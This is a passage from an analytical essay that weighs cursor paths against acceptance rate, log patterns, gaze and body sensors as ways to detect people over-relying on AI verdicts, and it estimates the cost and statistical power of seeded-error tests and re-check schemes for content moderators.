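Key-press times did not show the Simon conflict, and students were even slightly slower when the location and direction matched. The cursor paths showed this conflict clearly. For the flanker conflict, however, key-press time had a larger effect size than any path measure.

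However, the times came from one group of students and the paths from another, and the analysis didn't include the cursor group's response times, which might have shown the Simon conflict too. *Effects of conflict in cognitive control* reports an experiment in which everyone answered with the mouse, and both conflicts appeared in response times as well as path curvature. The location of the arrows may also have attracted the cursor directly, as the red items did in Lins and Schöner's experiment, in which case the bend wouldn't be a sign of indecision.

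More convincing evidence comes from studies that measured both path and timing from the same movements. *Using dynamic monitoring of choices to predict and understand risk preferences* reports three preregistered studies in which people accepted or rejected gambles. How directly the cursor moved to the chosen answer predicted people's attitudes to risk better than their reaction times did, even on single trials. In *Decisions in Motion*, people chose between €8 now and €16 later, and their cursor paths in the first choice predicted how they would choose when the amounts changed. According to Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues, early cursor movements predicted these later choices independently of response time. This is incremental validity, although the outcome was how much people valued a delayed reward, not reliance on advice.

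Fisher (2025) recorded eye movements and cursor paths together in two experiments on choices that involve risk or a delay. Both predicted what people chose, according to the journal OBHDP's summary, *Your computer mouse and your eye movements help predict your choices*. The summary suggests that eye movements show what people are looking at, while the cursor may show what they are considering. If so, the two would complement each other in oversight tasks, since eye-tracking could help find posts that the moderator didn't read, and cursor paths could help find posts that she doubted. But an employer that can read the choice in the log has little use for a prediction of it. Predicting the choice is also easy towards the end of a path, when the cursor is nearly on the button.

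Cursor paths are more likely to be informative in these tasks than in the moderator's. Someone deciding about a gamble reads a few numbers, with no hidden error to miss, and feels torn because she wants the money and fears the loss. In the second life-support experiment, 10 of the 11 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis hadn't checked or hadn't noticed the contradiction, so they had no such conflict for a path to reveal.

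### What the alternatives detect

The past acceptance rate is probably the hardest of the simple measures to beat. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time as a person programs. Fifty-five students on an introductory course used it for up to an hour. Without warning them, Clover occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit what they were doing, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up.

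Students who pressed tab to accept a larger share of all suggestions also accepted a larger share of these planted errors, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Their average time before acting on a suggestion had a correlation of only −0.26 with accepted errors, which is borderline significant for 55 people. Based on the squared correlations, acceptance rate accounts for 53% of the variation in ranks and time accounts for 7%.

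Part of the 0.73 is built in, because accepting a planted error also counts towards the acceptance rate. It also compares students rather than individual suggestions. If the moderator accepts 95% of verdicts, her employer can learn something about her from that figure but can't use it to choose between two posts she accepted on the same afternoon. A path score has the best chance of adding something when comparing individual decisions like these.

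Fuller logs of what people do on a page might also help. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people as they ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them. They scored over-reliance by the share of these errors that reached a person's finished work, except in the ranking task, where they compared the person's results with and without the chatbot. They then cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar windows and looked for groups that came mostly from high scorers or mostly from low scorers.

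Five patterns emerged:

| Pattern in Liu and colleagues | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Often, without editing | Less often, with edits |
| Start of the task | No such pattern | Read the task before acting |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back for each step | Read the answer, then worked alone |
| Moving around the page | Scrolled roughly, moved long passages | Went to exact places, made small edits |
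| Hesitating | Paused, typed and deleted a question, then accepted | No such pattern |

The hesitation pattern is the most relevant because the people who showed it seem to have doubted the AI and then deferred to it. One participant described arguing with the chatbot until it convinced them. But the pattern comes from only nine people, all in the ranking task, and the chatbot had instructions never to back down. The signs of doubt were a pause and a typed question, which can be detected without a path score.

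The scores also apply to whole tasks, so every window from a 15-minute session has the same over-reliance score, even if the person was checking carefully during that window. A new 50-second window starts every second, so the session produces 900 − 50 + 1 = 851 windows, and consecutive windows share 49 seconds of data. A large group of windows may therefore come from only a few people. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a predictive model, so it's unclear how accurately these patterns would identify over-reliance in somebody new.

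Reading time is another simple measure. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 people sorted facts about food from myths and could choose to see ChatGPT's answer and explanation. People who generally prefer to leave decisions to others asked for the answer more often and spent less time on the explanation. This links reading time to a habit of deferring, but not to accepting errors. In the first life-support experiment, the students who caught the aid's mistake had spent longer on each reading than usual, which is closer to what an employer wants to detect.

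Eye-tracking results are mixed. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, asked people to fill in a grid showing how a structure of coloured cubes would look from above or below. After they had filled in four squares, an AI's suggested grid appeared. The larger the share of time people spent looking at the suggestion, the more their final answer agreed with it, and the correlation was strong. However, the gaze measure may partly have recorded copying, since people have to look repeatedly at a grid of coloured squares to copy it, whereas a moderator can follow a one-word verdict after a single glance. Nagendran and colleagues found no such clear link between gaze and reliance among their intensive-care doctors.

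Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tested whether an AI's errors attract attention even when people don't report noticing them. They showed people pairs of images with supposed AI classifications, asked which of two events on the screen came first, and used the answers to estimate how people had divided their attention. Wrongly classified images didn't draw more attention than correctly classified ones, but images that were hard to classify did. Errors reduced people's overall capacity for attention, with no sign that this helped them judge the classifications. The researchers see limited potential for visual attention as an indicator of appropriate trust. Their results also suggest that gaze, like the cursor, may respond to difficulty more than to error.

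Body sensors appear to track trust better than cursor paths do, but that doesn't make them a better measure of reliance. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, recorded 40 people's eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature while they read health information in a laboratory. A model trained on these signals distinguished high from low trust ratings with 73% accuracy. In the tweet experiment, trust and all the other predictors together explained at most 8% of the variation in any cursor measure. But trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in reliance among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, so even an accurate estimate of someone's trust may not predict whether she will accept an error.

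| Measure | What the evidence links it to | Strength of the link | Extra cost to an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past acceptance rate | Accepting planted errors | Correlation of 0.73 | None |
| Time before acting | Accepting planted errors | Correlation of −0.26 | None |
| Log patterns | Planted errors in finished work | No accuracy figure | Software that records typing and copying |
| Cursor path | Difficulty of survey questions | 1 to 3 points more accuracy than time alone | Code on the page, a suitable layout, a record of each person's habits |
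| Gaze | Agreement with the AI | Strong correlation | An eye-tracker, calibration, sitting still |
| Gaze and body sensors | Self-reported trust | 73% accuracy | An eye-tracker and sensors on the skin |

Only the first three rows involve errors that people accepted. They come from two studies, and in both the researchers had planted the errors.

### The price of seeded errors

Seeded errors test over-reliance directly. If the classifier labels a known harmless joke a threat and the moderator removes it, her decision shows the over-reliance, so researchers don't have to infer it from her hand movements, gaze or skin response. Any other measure must be validated against seeded errors, or against real errors that somebody has independently confirmed. But seeded errors have drawbacks that could make a good substitute worth having.

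Seeded-error tests produce little data about each person. If a moderator accepts 3 of 10 seeded errors, her true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If she accepts 30 of 100, the range is still 21% to 40%. Anthropic's test of permission requests used one dangerous command per tester, which is enough to estimate how the 1,053 testers behave as a group but reveals very little about any one of them. A path score, by contrast, is available for every decision made with a mouse.

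The time needed depends on the work. Ten seeded posts a day at ten seconds each take less than two minutes, and after ten days the employer has its 100 items. If each item is a code change that takes ten minutes to review, 100 items take a programmer more than 16 hours. A path score can't help there because code review produces no usable path.

A seeded error can also have effects outside the test. If the moderator removes the harmless joke and the system carries out her decision, a real user loses a post. The employer can prevent this by using copies of old posts and checking each decision against a list of seeded items before acting on it. But lists go out of date, and records get copied. If the company later trains its classifier on moderators' decisions without excluding the seeded ones, the new classifier will learn to label such jokes as threats. In Clover, an accepted error stayed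 in the student's own program until the student found it.

The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A moderator who catches every crude planted mistake may miss the subtle ones the classifier makes. Hutchison and colleagues note that their planted lines didn't fully reproduce an AI's spontaneous errors. They also didn't tell the students about the errors, with approval from their university's ethics board, because a warning would have defeated the purpose. An employer would have to tell its moderators that it sometimes tests them, though not necessarily when.

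### Choosing which decisions to re-check

Path scores might be more useful for deciding which verdicts to re-check than for judging people. Suppose an employer can afford a second moderator to re-check 100 of every 1,000 accepted verdicts, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain 5 wrong verdicts on average. The employer can do better by ranking the accepted verdicts with a model and re-checking the top 100.

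Suppose that the simple measures together rank a wrong acceptance above a right one 76% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the averages for wrong and right acceptances are then 1 standard deviation apart. A path score that is independent of the simple measures, and has averages d standard deviations apart, increases this separation to

√(1² + d²)

In the tweet experiment, the equivalent figure for speed and trust was about 0.24. If a path score were as informative about accepted errors as speed was about trust, the separation would rise from 1 to √1.058, or 1.03.

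| How the employer chooses 100 acceptances | Wrong ranked above right | Wrong verdicts found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 5 |
| Simple measures | 76% | 18 |
| Simple measures and a path score with d = 0.24 | 77% | 18 |
| Simple measures and a path score with d = 0.65 | 80% | 21 |

The weak path score would find about one extra error per 2,000 acceptances. To find three more per 1,000, the path score alone would have to rank a wrong acceptance above a right one 68% of the time. No published result suggests that paths can do this for accepted errors. These estimates also assume that the path score is uncorrelated with the simple measures, both among wrong acceptances and among right ones. A correlation of just 0.24 in each group would reduce the weak score's contribution to zero.

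The starting figure of 76% is an assumption. A path score has more room to help where the simple measures work badly. It could also be worth using if the employer mainly wants to find posts where the moderator doubted the classifier's verdict but deferred to it, since those doubts may reflect information the classifier lacks. The second moderator should then judge the post without seeing the verdict or the earlier decision, or she might defer as well.

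Before using path scores this way, an employer would need to run both models in the background on the same acceptances, with the same number of re-checks for each. It should also re-check a random sample of the posts that neither model selects. Otherwise it will find errors only in the posts the models select and could conclude that the rest have none.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that, in every 1,000 acceptances, the model with the path score finds 6 errors that the simple model misses and misses 3 that the simple model finds. After n thousand acceptances, the expected advantage is 3n errors, with a standard deviation of about √(9n). For an 80% chance of detecting it, the advantage should be about 2.8 standard deviations:

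3n / √(9n) = √n = 2.8, so n ≈ 8

That is 8,000 acceptances, about 400 of them wrong, and more if some moderators make most of the errors. The employer should then tell the moderators what the path score is for and repeat the trial, to check whether they learn to game it.
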